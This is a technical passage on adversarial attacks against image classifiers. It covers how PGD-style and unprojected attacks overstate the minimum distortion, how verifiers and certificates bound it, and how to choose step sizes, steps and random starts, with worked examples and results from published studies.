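Another remedy is to change the step size. Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein developed for AutoAttack, halves its step when progress stalls and resumes from the best image so far. With the cross-entropy loss, it outperformed the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 models. But Doldo and colleagues obtained lower robust accuracy with fixed-step PGD than with Auto-PGD on five of their seven CIFAR models, by more than ten points on three of them. They ran Auto-PGD without tuning it, and such large gaps are hard to reconcile with the earlier comparison.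 Whichever attack is stronger, they recommend starting with the one that needs less compute, since an image on which it fools the classifier needs no further testing.

### Finding a distance by binary search

A projected attack can also measure distance if the attacker repeats it with different budgets. Cinà and colleagues use this method to compare fixed-budget attacks with minimum-norm ones. They start with a budget of 1/255 in L∞ or 1 in L2. If the attack fails, they double the budget, and if it succeeds, they halve it. Once they have one budget that fails and another that succeeds, they test the midpoint and repeat.

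Suppose the smallest L∞ perturbation the attack can find for some image is 9.3 brightness levels. The runs at 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels fail, and the run at 16 succeeds. The search then tries 12, 10, 9, 9.5 and 9.25 levels, and the attack succeeds at 12, 10 and 9.5. After ten runs, the search has narrowed this minimum to between 9.25 and 9.5 levels.

AttackBench allows 2,000 passes through the network for each image. A PGD step takes two passes, one for the scores and one for the gradient, so the ten runs can have 100 steps each. The six failed runs use all 100, so the search takes more than 600 steps even if every successful run stops at the first error. An unprojected attack with steps of a quarter of a level would need 38 steps on a linear classifier and would return the same 9.5 levels.

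On a curved boundary, the additional steps let the attack find a shorter distance. In the example with the gap 1 − x₁ − 4x₂², the lowest gap on a surface of radius ε is 15/16 − 4ε², which the attack reaches if it has enough steps to finish sliding. Starting from a failure at 0.25 and a success at 0.5, the search fails at 0.375, 0.438 and 0.469 and succeeds at 0.4844. That is within 0.001 of the minimum distortion, whereas the unprojected attack stopped at 0.58.

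The search relies on an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeding at any larger one. A larger ball contains every error in a smaller one, but the attack may still miss them. Carlini and colleagues consider it a sign of a faulty attack if the success rate falls as the budget grows. If the attack succeeds at 16 levels but then misses an error that exists within 8, the search never tries a budget below 8.

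Each image in a batch soon needs its own budget, and Cinà and colleagues found that only Adversarial Library supports this. With other libraries, the user has to attack images one at a time or group them by budget.

One argument for minimum-norm attacks is that they save computation. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, point out that PGD must be rerun for every budget, while one run of a minimum-norm attack gives robust accuracy at all of them. Some minimum-norm attacks avoid the reruns by adapting the radius as they go.

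Fixed-budget attacks still find small perturbations when they are rerun at different budgets, if they get the same total number of passes as minimum-norm attacks. AttackBench scores each attack by how closely it matches the smallest perturbations that any attack in the benchmark found, where 100% is a perfect match. On CIFAR-10 in L2, Auto-PGD with a binary search over budgets scored 92.9%, level with DDN, the best minimum-norm attack, but it took 709 seconds while DDN took 278. In L∞, two versions of Auto-PGD came first and second, and ordinary PGD came fourth.

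### Past the decision boundary

The cross-entropy loss does not change abruptly at the decision boundary. With two classes, it is log 2 ≈ 0.69 there and continues to rise on the misclassified side. An attack that maximizes the loss within a budget therefore continues past the boundary to images that the classifier gets wrong with more confidence.

Within a fixed budget, an attack can increase the classifier's confidence in the wrong class without being penalized for distance. In the curved example with ε = 0.5, the attack can move from its first error at (0.25, 0.43) to (0.125, 0.48), where the gradient points directly away from the original input. The gap falls from 0 to −0.06, while the distance stays at 0.5. Without a budget, greater confidence usually means a larger change to the input. On the linear classifier, the first error has a gap of −0.05, and the wrong class has a probability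 of 51%. After ten sign steps, the probability is 73%, but the distance has grown from 0.15 to 0.40.

An attacker without access to the target model can train a substitute, attack that, and hope that the altered image also fools the target. The two models will not have exactly the same boundary, so an image that barely crosses the substitute's boundary may still lie on the correct side of the target's. The attacker may therefore want an image that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence. Demontis and colleagues chose attacks that maximise confidence within a budget for this reason.

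*PGD-Imp* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much distance the steps past the boundary can add on a real network. They attacked a ResNet-50 with an L∞ budget of two brightness levels. After 100 steps of PGD, every image fooled the classifier, at an average L2 distance of 2.44. When they stopped each run at an early error, every image still fooled the classifier, but the average distance fell by about a third, to 1.60, and the average number of steps fell to 9.9.

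The stopping test begins only when the change is large enough to survive rounding to whole brightness levels, so it may miss an earlier error. The full attack also does not use projection. Its step sizes add up to ε, so the image cannot leave the ball, and the first steps are the smallest. With the same budget, this version fooled the classifier on 99.9% of the images at an average distance of 0.86, little more than half the distance with early stopping alone.

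## Why the measured size is only an upper bound, and how loose it can be

The average distances from the PGD-Imp experiment, 2.44, 1.60 and 0.86, all came from attacks on the same ResNet-50. Every error the attacks found was real, but the network's minimum distortions were the same each time, so at least the two larger averages must overstate them.

If a valid image at distance r from the original x gets the wrong label, then m(x) ≤ r. Anyone can confirm this with one pass through the network, however the attacker found the image. But this doesn't rule out an error closer to x. That would require ruling out every image closer than r, and an attack that stops after three steps has tested only the original and three others.

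An image with a measured size of 0.15 is not robust at any budget of 0.15 or more, and it may not be robust at 0.10 either. A robustness curve drawn from measured sizes therefore lies on or above the true curve at every budget. An attack that reaches its step cap without causing an error gives no upper bound.

### Where the excess comes from

Part of the excess comes from the last step, which can overshoot the decision boundary. The overshoot adds at most the step size α if the attacker measures distance in the same norm as the steps.

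The attack's path can add much more to the measured size. It may cross the boundary far from the nearest point, as in the curved example, where the attack stopped at 0.58 although an error existed at 0.484. It may also lead to a wrong class other than the nearest one. Smaller steps do not help with either problem, because they only follow the same path more closely.

The choice of norm can also add to the excess. In the linear example with two pixels, the three sign steps end at an L2 distance of 0.212, against a minimum of 0.2. About 0.002 of the excess comes from taking sign steps but reporting an L2 distance, and the other 0.010 is overshoot. With thousands of pixels and very unequal weights, the norm mismatch can add more than the overshoot.

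Only someone who knows the minimum distortion can split the excess in this way. On a real network, an attacker can find the overshoot by bisecting the last step, but can't tell from the run how much of the remaining distance, from the input to the point where the path crossed the boundary, was necessary.

### How the cross-entropy loss weighs the wrong classes

The direction of the path depends on the loss. Substituting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy gives

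L = −z(y) + log Σⱼ exp z(j)

The gradient of the logarithm is an average of the gradients of all the scores, weighted by their probabilities:

∇L = −∇z(y) + Σⱼ p(j) · ∇z(j)

The probabilities add up to one, so ∇z(y) equals Σⱼ p(j) · ∇z(y) and can move inside the sum. The term for the correct class then cancels, which leaves the formula given earlier:

∇L = Σ p(j) · ∇[z(j) − z(y)], summed over all classes j other than y.

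Each wrong class pulls the image in the direction that closes its own logit gap fastest. The strength of the pull is the probability of that class times the length of the gap's gradient. For two wrong classes a and b, the ratio of the probabilities is

p(a) / p(b) = exp(gap to b − gap to a)

so a class with a smaller gap gets more weight, and the weight grows exponentially with the difference.

In a linear model, the distance to a class is its gap divided by the norm of the gap's gradient, and the minimum distortion is the smallest of these distances (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019, on DeepFool). A class with a large gap can therefore be the nearest if its gap closes quickly as the input moves. The cross-entropy weights don't reflect this ratio, so an attack can miss the nearest class.

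### A three-class example

Suppose an image can move by u in one direction and by v in another, perpendicular to the first. The classifier is linear, and the correct class leads two wrong classes, A and B, by

gap to A = 1 − 5u

gap to B = 0.5 − v

| Wrong class | Gap at the start | Norm of the gradient | L2 distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The minimum distortion is 0.2, in the direction of A. We assume that the attacker takes very small normalised steps, so overshoot has no effect.

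An attack that tries to raise the highest wrong score will target B, because B trails the correct class by only 0.5. Each step raises v and leaves the gap to A at 1. The attack ends at a distance of 0.5, which is 2.5 times the minimum of 0.2. An attack that maximises the negative of the smallest logit gap follows exactly this path. The ratio can also be larger. If the gradient for B had a norm of 0.1, the same attack would end at a distance of 5, and the minimum distortion would still be 0.2.

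The cross-entropy does better here. At the start, B has a probability of 31% and A has 19%, but A's gradient is five times as long, so A contributes about three times as much as B to the loss gradient. As the image moves towards A, the gap to A shrinks and A's contribution grows. The path meets the boundary with A at u = 0.2 and v = 0.043, a distance of 0.204, which is about 2% more than the minimum.

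Multiplying all the logits by 10 raises the gaps to 10 and 5, and the gradient norms to 50 and 10. The distances are still 0.2 and 0.5, and the classifier assigns every image the same label as before, but the probability of the correct class rises from 51% to over 99%. The gaps now differ by 5 instead of 0.5, so A's probability is only e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of B's. Even with its longer gradient, A pulls only 3% as hard as B. The attack ends at v = 0.5, having moved 0.004 towards A.

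The path can be worked out for any factor k. The ratio of the two pulls is 5 · exp(k(5u − v − 0.5)), and integrating it from the starting point gives

1 − exp(−5ku) = 25 · exp(−k/2) · (1 − exp(−kv))

The attack reaches A first if k is below 2 · log 24, or about 6.36, and B first if k is above it.

| Logits multiplied by | Probability of the correct class at the start | Class reached | Measured size |
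|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | A | 0.204 |
| 2 | 67% | A | 0.206 |
| 4 | 87% | A | 0.218 |
| 6 | 95% | A | 0.336 |
| 10 | 99% | B | 0.500 |

Two classifiers with identical decision boundaries can have measured sizes that differ by a factor of nearly 2.5. Anyone who read those sizes as distances to the boundary would conclude that the more confident classifier was more robust. With still larger factors, the gradient can vanish in the computer's arithmetic, which is a separate problem.

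Dividing the logits by a large constant before the attack would fix this example but not the general problem. Very small logits give all the wrong classes nearly the same weight, so the attack moves the input toward all of them at once. In the earlier example with two equally close wrong classes, this lengthened the path by a factor of √2. With K such classes the factor is √K, or 3 for the nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10.

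Running a separate targeted attack for each wrong class avoids both errors in this linear case. With the logits multiplied by 10, the attack aimed at A ends at a distance of 0.200. If the boundary is curved, a targeted attack can still cross it at a point other than the nearest one.

In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) offer some indirect evidence on whether real networks resemble this example. They trained ten binary classifiers, one for each class of CIFAR-10, and combined them into a single model whose label is the class with the highest score. With an L2 budget of 0.5, an attack on the softmax of all ten scores reduced accuracy to 63.6%, while an attack on the softmax of only the two highest scores reduced it to 70.8%. At a budget of 1.0, the figures were 34.0% and 42.8%. Concentrating on the runner-up thus missed errors that an attack on all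 the classes found. The test covers one unusual model at fixed budgets, and it doesn't measure how far away the nearest error was.

Qian and colleagues also compared perturbation sizes directly and found that it takes a smaller change to fool a ten-class model than a binary one. In the linear examples above, adding wrong classes can only lengthen an attack's path relative to the minimum. If real networks behave similarly, this source of excess would have reduced the measured difference between the two models.

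### Comparisons with exact minimum distortions

Measuring the excess on a network requires the true minimum, which a computer can find for small networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and the smallest change that causes an error within that pattern is easy to calculate. However, 50 units allow about 10¹⁵ patterns. A complete verifier is a program that searches them all, ruling out large groups at a time, and it always finds the true minimum if given enough time.

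Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, checked an attack with Reluplex, a verifier that decides whether an error exists within a given distance. They started from the distance the attack had found and used binary search to find the smallest distance that causes an error, to within 0.001. The network was tiny, with about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units, but it labelled 97% of MNIST digits correctly. They tested ten images with each of the nine wrong labels as a target, which made 90 cases.

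In L∞, the verifier finished 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases, the Carlini–Wagner attack found an average distance of 0.042, compared with an exact average of 0.038, and the average excess was 11.6%. On a second copy of the network, trained on adversarial examples, the verifier finished 81 cases, and the average excess was again 11.6%. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for small perturbations, so an unprojected attack would probably overestimate the minimum distance by more.

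The attack sometimes overestimated the distance by much more than the average. For one image of a 9, the exact distances on the second network were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's. When the attack did badly for one target label, it tended to do badly for others too. Carlini, Katz and colleagues found that in the worst cases, gradient descent initially moved away from the nearest error and then settled in a worse local minimum. Gradient descent found the exact solution if they first moved the image slightly towards it, but a slight move in a random direction did not help much. Restarting an attack from random points may therefore not remove this kind of overestimate.

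The comparison of the two networks was more accurate than the individual distances. In the 35 cases that the verifier finished on both networks, the attack's average distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18 after adversarial training, a factor of 4.3. The exact average rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack overestimated the distance by about the same proportion on both networks, so the errors nearly cancelled in the ratio. The scaled logits in the three-class example show that such errors don't always cancel.

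Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake tested PGD itself on a larger scale in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). They wrote the search for an error as a mixed-integer program, a kind of problem for which fast commercial solvers exist. The program needs a 0-or-1 variable only for each ReLU unit that could be either on or off within the permitted ball. On one network with 4,804 units, only about 121 needed a variable for the average image at a budget of 0.1.

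This settled the question for every MNIST test image on several networks. The table covers four networks with the same architecture, each trained to resist changes up to a different L∞ budget and then attacked at that budget. The last column leaves out images the network gets wrong without an attack.

| Budget | Error with no attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
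|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD can have a miss rate of 43% even if it overstates distances only slightly. If an image has a minimum distortion of 0.39 and the attack can only find an error at 0.41, the excess is about 5%, but at a budget of 0.4 the image counts as missed. Tjeng and colleagues found that many misses were of this kind. From a single random start, PGD nearly always succeeded when the minimum distortion was small, and its success rate fell sharply as the minimum approached the budget. Their explanation is that a ball only slightly larger than the minimum distortion contains few errors, so few starting points lead to one. They also point out that a developer could exploit this by training a network whose nearest errors lie just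 inside the usual budget. Its robust accuracy measured with PGD would then be high even though the network is vulnerable.

Marro and Lombardi made the largest direct comparison of distances in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023). They attacked 2,241 images from MNIST and 2,269 from CIFAR-10, each on nine networks with between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. For each image, they kept the shortest L∞ distance found by seven methods, including PGD, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and plain random noise. They then computed the exact minimum distance with Tjeng and colleagues' verifier.

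On average, the best distance the pool found was 4.09% too large on MNIST and 2.21% too large on CIFAR-10. In 98% of the CIFAR-10 cases, the difference was less than one brightness level. The excess was also predictable, since a straight line relating the pool's distances to the exact ones explained more than 99% of the variation in the exact distances. Marro and Lombardi reasonably conclude that an attack that always overstates the distance by 10% would be as useful as an exact one, because the user could correct for it.

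There are reasons to expect a larger excess from a single unprojected run on an ordinary network:

- The figures describe the best of seven attacks on each image, and no member of the pool can do better than that.
- The solver failed to find a proven optimum in 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases. The averages exclude these, and they may well be the cases in which attacks also struggle.
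- The networks were small and inaccurate. Those trained in the standard way on CIFAR-10 labelled only 48% to 56% of the images correctly.

A correction fitted on such networks could be wrong for a large one, and the exact distances needed to check it would be missing.

More recent work has not closed this gap. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) used complete verifiers and a binary search to estimate the largest L∞ change to each image that provably leaves its label unchanged. This worked for twelve fully connected MNIST networks, but they found that complete verification required too much computation to give dependable results for their convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

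Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, compared PGD with near-exact solutions on 100 CIFAR-10 cases, using a network with about 57% accuracy. They fixed the budget and compared the lowest logit gap found, rather than the distance to an error. They counted PGD only when it found an error, which happened in 42 cases at a budget of 0.03 and in 21 at a budget of 0.01. PGD's gaps were on average 0.20 and 0.17 above the true minimum, while their own method came within 0.003 and 0.0005. PGD therefore stops short of the worst case within a ball, even on a modest network. Converting that shortfall into a distance would require knowing how fast the gap closes near the decision boundary.

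For networks of practical size, researchers mostly compare attacks with one another, as in AttackBench. *Adversarial Frontiers* calls the shortest distances that a pool of attacks finds the attack frontier, and notes that the frontier depends on which attacks are in the pool. If they all miss the same nearby error, the frontier distance is too large, and all the attacks look better than they are.

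### Bracketing the true value from below

A certificate limits the minimum distortion from the other side. It is a proof that no error exists within some distance ℓ of the image. Together with a misclassified image at distance r, it gives

ℓ ≤ m(x) ≤ r

so the excess is at most r − ℓ. If ℓ is 0.10 and r is 0.12, the measured size is at most 20% too large, whatever path the attack took. If ℓ is 0.02, it could be six times too large.

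The curved classifier from the previous section shows how such a proof works. Its logit gap is 1 − x₁ − 4x₂², which equals 1 at the original image, (0, 0). The gradient of the gap is (−1, −8x₂), so at a distance t from the original its norm is at most √(1 + 64t²). Within a distance R of the original, the gap therefore falls by at most R · √(1 + 64R²). This is less than 1 when R is below 0.343, which proves that no error lies closer than that.

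The bound is crude because it applies the steepest slope at the edge of the ball to the whole ball, although the gap cannot fall that fast near the centre. If we instead let the bound on the slope grow with t and add up the possible fall over thin shells, the certified distance rises to 0.459. The unprojected attack gives an upper bound of 0.58, so the minimum distortion must lie between these two values. Its true value is 0.484.

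Verifiers for neural networks also trade precision for speed. The simplest method works through the network layer by layer and calculates the range of values that each unit could take for any image in the ball. It assumes that all the inputs to a unit can reach their worst values at once, although there may be no single image for which they do. The calculated range therefore contains every possible score and many impossible ones. If the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case, no image in the ball is misclassified. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the user can try a smaller ball or a slower method. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes current tools as either approximating the answer or using more computation for a complete search.

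The certified lower bound on m(x) is often looser than the upper bound. On small MNIST networks trained in the ordinary way, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified L∞ distance from the fast verifiers they compared was less than half the true minimum, and the gap grew for deeper networks. According to *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee any constant fraction of the true distance unless P = NP. A fast verifier may still do well on many networks, but multiplying its result by a fixed factor won't always give a safe estimate of m(x).

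Training can narrow the gap between the lower and upper bounds by producing networks that are easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues examined a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units that its developers had trained for this purpose. At a budget of 8/255, they proved that its error rate under attack lay between 77.29% and 77.60%. But the training made the network less accurate, and it misclassified 72.93% of unaltered images.

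*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports a similar bracket for two networks at a budget of 0.1. PGD fooled the first on 12% of the inputs and the second on 10%, and the verifier left at most 12% uncertified for each. The two figures agree to within rounding for the first network, but about 2% of the inputs are unresolved for the second, because PGD found no error and the verifier found no proof. These brackets bound the share of vulnerable images at one budget. Bracketing the minimum distortion of a single image requires running the verifier at several budgets.

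Some methods estimate a lower bound without proving it. In *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) paired an early-stopped PGD attack with CLEVER, which measures gradients at sampled points around the image and extrapolates to the steepest slope in the neighbourhood. The sample can miss a narrow region with a steeper slope, and the estimated lower bound may then exceed the true minimum distance. Siedel and colleagues say that only the attack's distance is guaranteed, and they found that CLEVER fell short of their expectations.

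## Choosing the step size and the number of steps

An unprojected attack requires a step size α and a cap T on the number of steps. Steps that are too long carry the image well past the decision boundary. Shorter steps need a higher cap to cover the same distance, because T steps of size α can move the image at most Tα from the original. For example, 40 steps of a quarter of a brightness level can move the image at most ten levels, so the attack must fail on every image whose minimum distortion is above that.

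### How far the attack can reach

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, encountered this limit with ordinary PGD. They attacked a small neural network that detects network intrusions from 43 numerical features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Each attack took ten steps, at budgets of up to 0.30. They averaged the accuracy over all the budgets, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

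| Step size | Furthest that ten steps can go | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step as long as the whole budget, brought the average down to 0.713. PGD did better only with the two step sizes that can reach 0.30. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to the projection, which they think cuts the steps short at small budgets, and they consider the effect specific to normalised tabular data. But their explanation requires ten steps of 0.01 to add up to 0.30, when they add up to 0.10, and the same shortfall would occur with images.

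One recommendation is to set the step size α to the budget divided by the number of steps. The attack can then just reach the budget if every step points in the same direction, but on neural networks the direction often changes. Durgule measured the angle between successive gradients on two models that classify small pictures of clothing. At the first step, the average cosine was 0.758 (about 41 degrees) for the model trained against changes of up to 0.1, and 0.198 (about 79 degrees) for the one trained against changes of up to 0.2. Two normalised steps at those angles would move an image by 1.88α and 1.55α instead of 2α. If every step were perpendicular to the whole change so far, 100 steps would move the image only as far as ten steps in a straight line.

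The step cap should therefore be high. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, suggested 1,000 steps as a safe starting point. In the longer guide that replaced this advice, Carlini and colleagues are less definite. They say that attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at a budget of 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, but they also cite a case that took a million. A high cap adds little computation to an unprojected attack, because most images are misclassified early and the attack on them stops there.

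### Overshoot and bisection

If an attack with sign steps starts from the original image, each pixel's total change is a whole multiple of α, so the measured L∞ size is too. The only exceptions come from clipping. For example, a pixel that starts at 0.03 and is clipped to 0 has changed by 0.03 whatever the step size, and if no other pixel has changed more, the measured size is 0.03.

In the linear example that starts at (0.4, 0.2), the minimum distortion is 0.143. The measured size depends on where the multiples of α fall relative to 0.143.

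| Step size | Steps | Measured size | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2 | 0.28 | 96% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.15 | 5% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.16 | 12% |
| 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 | 5% |

With a step size of 0.14, the first step stops just short of the boundary, so the second is almost entirely overshoot. Steps of 0.04 do slightly worse than steps of 0.05. Halving the step size is safer than shortening it by some other factor, because every multiple of α is also a multiple of α/2. So halving can never increase the measured size on a linear classifier with two classes.

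Overshoot also hides differences between images. With steps of two brightness levels, an image with a minimum distortion of 0.3 levels and another with 1.9 levels both get a measured distortion of 2. The problem is worst on undefended classifiers, where the distances are short. When an image is first misclassified after three steps, as the median image was in Doldo and colleagues' ImageNet test, overshoot can account for up to a third of the measured distortion.

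Bisection removes most of the overshoot. The attacker takes the last correctly classified image and the first misclassified one, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half of the interval whose ends have different labels. Each test halves the largest possible overshoot and requires the scores but no gradient. With α = 0.1 in the linear example, the label changes between (0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0). Four tests find a misclassified image at (0.25625, 0.05625), which is 0.144 from the original. Short steps alone would take 23 gradient steps of 0.00625 to reach the same image, instead of two steps of 0.1 and the four tests.

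The attacker can also search along the straight line from the misclassified image back to the original. This scales down the whole change, so any misclassified image found on the line is closer to the original than the starting one. Bisecting the last step doesn't guarantee a closer image, since that step may have moved the image back towards the original.

Croce and Hein's minimum-norm attack, FAB, finishes with a search of this kind. It uses the logit gaps at the two ends to estimate where the gap is zero, tests that point, and repeats, for three passes through the network in total. In the linear example, the gap is −0.4 at (0.2, 0) and 1 at the original input, so the estimate lies 0.4/1.4 of the way back, at (0.257, 0.057), which is the exact crossing point.

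Neither search can correct a poor direction. On the curved classifier with the gap 1 − x₁ − 4x₂², normalised steps of 0.05 starting from (0, 0.01) first cause an error at a distance of 0.651. Bisecting the last step reduces this to 0.621, and searching along the line to the original reduces it to 0.607. Both distances exceed the minimum distortion of 0.484.

### Step length in a different norm

A step that is short in L∞ can be long in L2. If a sign step changes all d values of an image by α, its L2 length is α√d. A step of one brightness level therefore has an L2 length of 0.217 on a CIFAR-10 image and 1.52 on a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, or 43% and 51% of the usual L2 budgets of 0.5 and 3. With sign steps of one level, every CIFAR-10 image that flips on the first step gets the same L2 size of 0.217, as long as all its values moved.

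Reusing an L∞ step size in L2 makes the attack too weak. A step size of 0.01 is reasonable in L∞, where it moves every value by 2.55 levels on the 0–255 scale. In L2, a step of 0.01 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by only 0.05 levels. Forty such steps cover a distance of at most 0.4, which is less than the usual L2 budget. Multiplying the step size α by √d, where d is the number of values in the input, keeps the change per value the same.

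### Why raw gradient steps stall

If the attacker adds η∇L to the image, where η is a constant, the steps are far shorter on confident images than on uncertain ones. On a linear classifier with two classes and weights w, each step lowers the logit gap G by η‖w‖₂² times the probability of the wrong class, which is 1/(1 + e^G). If the steps are small, the number needed to close the gap is about

(G + e^G − 1) / (η‖w‖₂²).

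The numerator is 2.7 for a gap of 1 and about 22,000 for a gap of 10. An image with a gap of 10 is ten times as far from the boundary as one with a gap of 1, but the attack needs about 8,100 times as many raw steps to get there. It spends 63% of those steps closing the first tenth of the gap. With normalised steps, it would need only ten times as many.

Raising η does not solve the problem, because when the gap starts at 10, the step that crosses the boundary is about 11,000 times as long as the first. An η large enough to get the image moving makes the last step overshoot badly. With a small η, the run reaches the step cap while the image is still close to the original, and the failed attack can be mistaken for robustness.

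### Why smaller steps need not give smaller sizes

Fixed-length steps also have a drawback. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) shows that PGD with sign steps amounts to a standard gradient method whose step size depends on the current gradient, and that such a method may fail to converge even on a convex problem. Instead of converging, the image can jump back and forth across a peak of the loss, as it does when projected attacks cycle.

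A shorter step can do worse than a longer one if the loss has a local peak on the correct side of the boundary. Suppose an image can move in only one direction, by a distance u. The logit gap falls from 1 to 0.2 as u rises to 0.10, climbs to 0.3 at u = 0.15, and then falls steadily, reaching zero at u = 0.30. Steps of 0.08 land at 0.08, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.32, so they skip the stretch where the gap rises, and the attack finds an error at 0.32. Steps of 0.04 land at 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. At 0.12 the gradient points backwards, so the attack returns to 0.08 and alternates between those two points, however many steps it is allowed.

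Experiments on real networks have not produced a general rule either. Croce and Hein ran PGD with three step sizes on 43 models, with 100 steps and five random starts each. The table gives the robust accuracy of five of the CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255 under the cross-entropy loss. The models are named after their developers.

| Model | α = ε/10 | α = ε/4 | α = 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% |
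| Shafahi and colleagues | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% |
| Chan and colleagues | 1.89% | 1.89% | 9.67% |
| Zhang and Wang | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% |

Lower figures again mean a stronger attack. Step size hardly matters for the first model, but the last model's figure ranges from 4% to 17% depending on it. A single step of 2ε can cross the entire permitted range. Croce and Hein suspect that the models on which this step size works best have a loss unsuited to gradient methods, and that PGD with such long steps acts more like an informed random search. They also found that very short steps keep raising the loss for longer than other step sizes do, but don't give better final results.

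Other researchers have settled on different values:

- For their paper on FAB, Croce and Hein tried six step sizes between ε/75 and ε, and chose ε/10 for L∞ and ε/4 for L2. On one defended model, whose logits they had divided by a million, changing the step from ε/10 to ε/2 lowered robust accuracy from 12.9% to 2.5%.
- *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) compared steps of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 at a budget of 8/255. The middle value worked best across the range of step counts.
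- *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) lists two common conventions. One is ε/4 in L∞ and ε/5 in L2, and the other is 2ε divided by the number of steps. For a 40-step attack in L∞ at 8/255, they give two levels and 0.4 levels.

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) concludes that PGD with default settings can be misleading, and recommends searching the settings exhaustively and using many random restarts.

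None of these values carries over directly to an unprojected attack. They are all tied to a budget ε, which an unprojected attack does not have, and they are used with projection, which makes long steps harmless. At a budget of 8/255, if a step moves the image 16 levels from the original, projection brings it back to 8. Without projection, the image stays 16 levels away, and if the label changes, the measured size is 16.

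The same caution applies to other improvements to PGD. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) multiplies the step for each pixel value by a separate random number, so that its length lies between 0 and 2α. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, this lowered robust accuracy from 47.04% to 45.92% with 20 steps, but only from 45.29% to 45.20% with 100 steps. Without projection, random lengths would inflate the L∞ size, because after one step the average change is α but the largest of the 3,072 changes is almost 2α. On a linear classifier whose weights all have the same magnitude, the gap falls about as much as if every value had moved by α, so the measured size is nearly twice what it needs to be.

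### Random starts and repeated runs

A random start also adds to the distance. If each value starts at a random point within r of its original, the L2 length of this noise is about r√(d/3), which is 32r for CIFAR-10 and 224r for ImageNet. With r at the usual L∞ budgets, the image moves 1.0 in L2 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on ImageNet before the first step, which exceeds the usual L2 budgets.

With a random start in L∞, some of the thousands of input values begin close to the noise limit r and then move further in the same direction, so after k steps of size α the distance is about r + kα, as long as the gradient keeps pointing the same way. The noise contributes little towards an error, because its effects on the logit gap mostly cancel. An image that would flip at 3 levels from a clean start flips at about 11 after a random start with r = 8 levels. In L2 the noise adds less distance, because it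 is nearly perpendicular to the path. Noise of length 0.1 and a path of length 0.3 combine to about 0.316. Searching back along the line to the original image cannot remove the noise, because it shrinks the noise and the useful part of the change by the same factor.

A little noise can still help. On the curved classifier, an offset of 0.01 shortened the distance from 1 to 0.58. Carlini and colleagues say that random offsets can reduce the distortion by 10%, and that at least ten starting points have proved effective. The 10% comes from Carlini and Wagner's work on minimum-norm attacks, which reduce the distance as they search. FAB can start each new run at half the best distance so far, because its steps pull the image back towards the original. But an unprojected attack keeps its noise to the end, so r should be small compared with the distances the attack is meant to measure.

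The attacker can run the attack several times and keep the shortest distance for each image. Each distance is an upper bound on the image's minimum distortion, so the shortest is the tightest bound. The runs may differ in starting point, step size, loss or target class, as long as the attacker measures every distance in the same norm.

The shortest distance has to be selected separately for each image. Suppose the first run returns distances of 4 and 12 levels for two images, and the second returns 12 and 4. Each run has a mean of 8, but the shortest distances have a mean of 4. Carlini and colleagues also recommend selecting image by image when combining different attacks. A comparison between two classifiers should give each the same number of runs, since additional runs can only shorten the distances.

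### Inputs that never flip

The classifier may still label some images correctly after T steps. Statisticians call such observations censored, as when a medical study ends while some patients are still alive. Those patients have survived at least as long as the study lasted, but an image's distance to the nearest error may be less than Tα, because an attack with a reach of 20 levels may miss an error 3 levels away. The distance for these images is therefore unknown, and it would be wrong to record it as zero or Tα, or to leave the images out.

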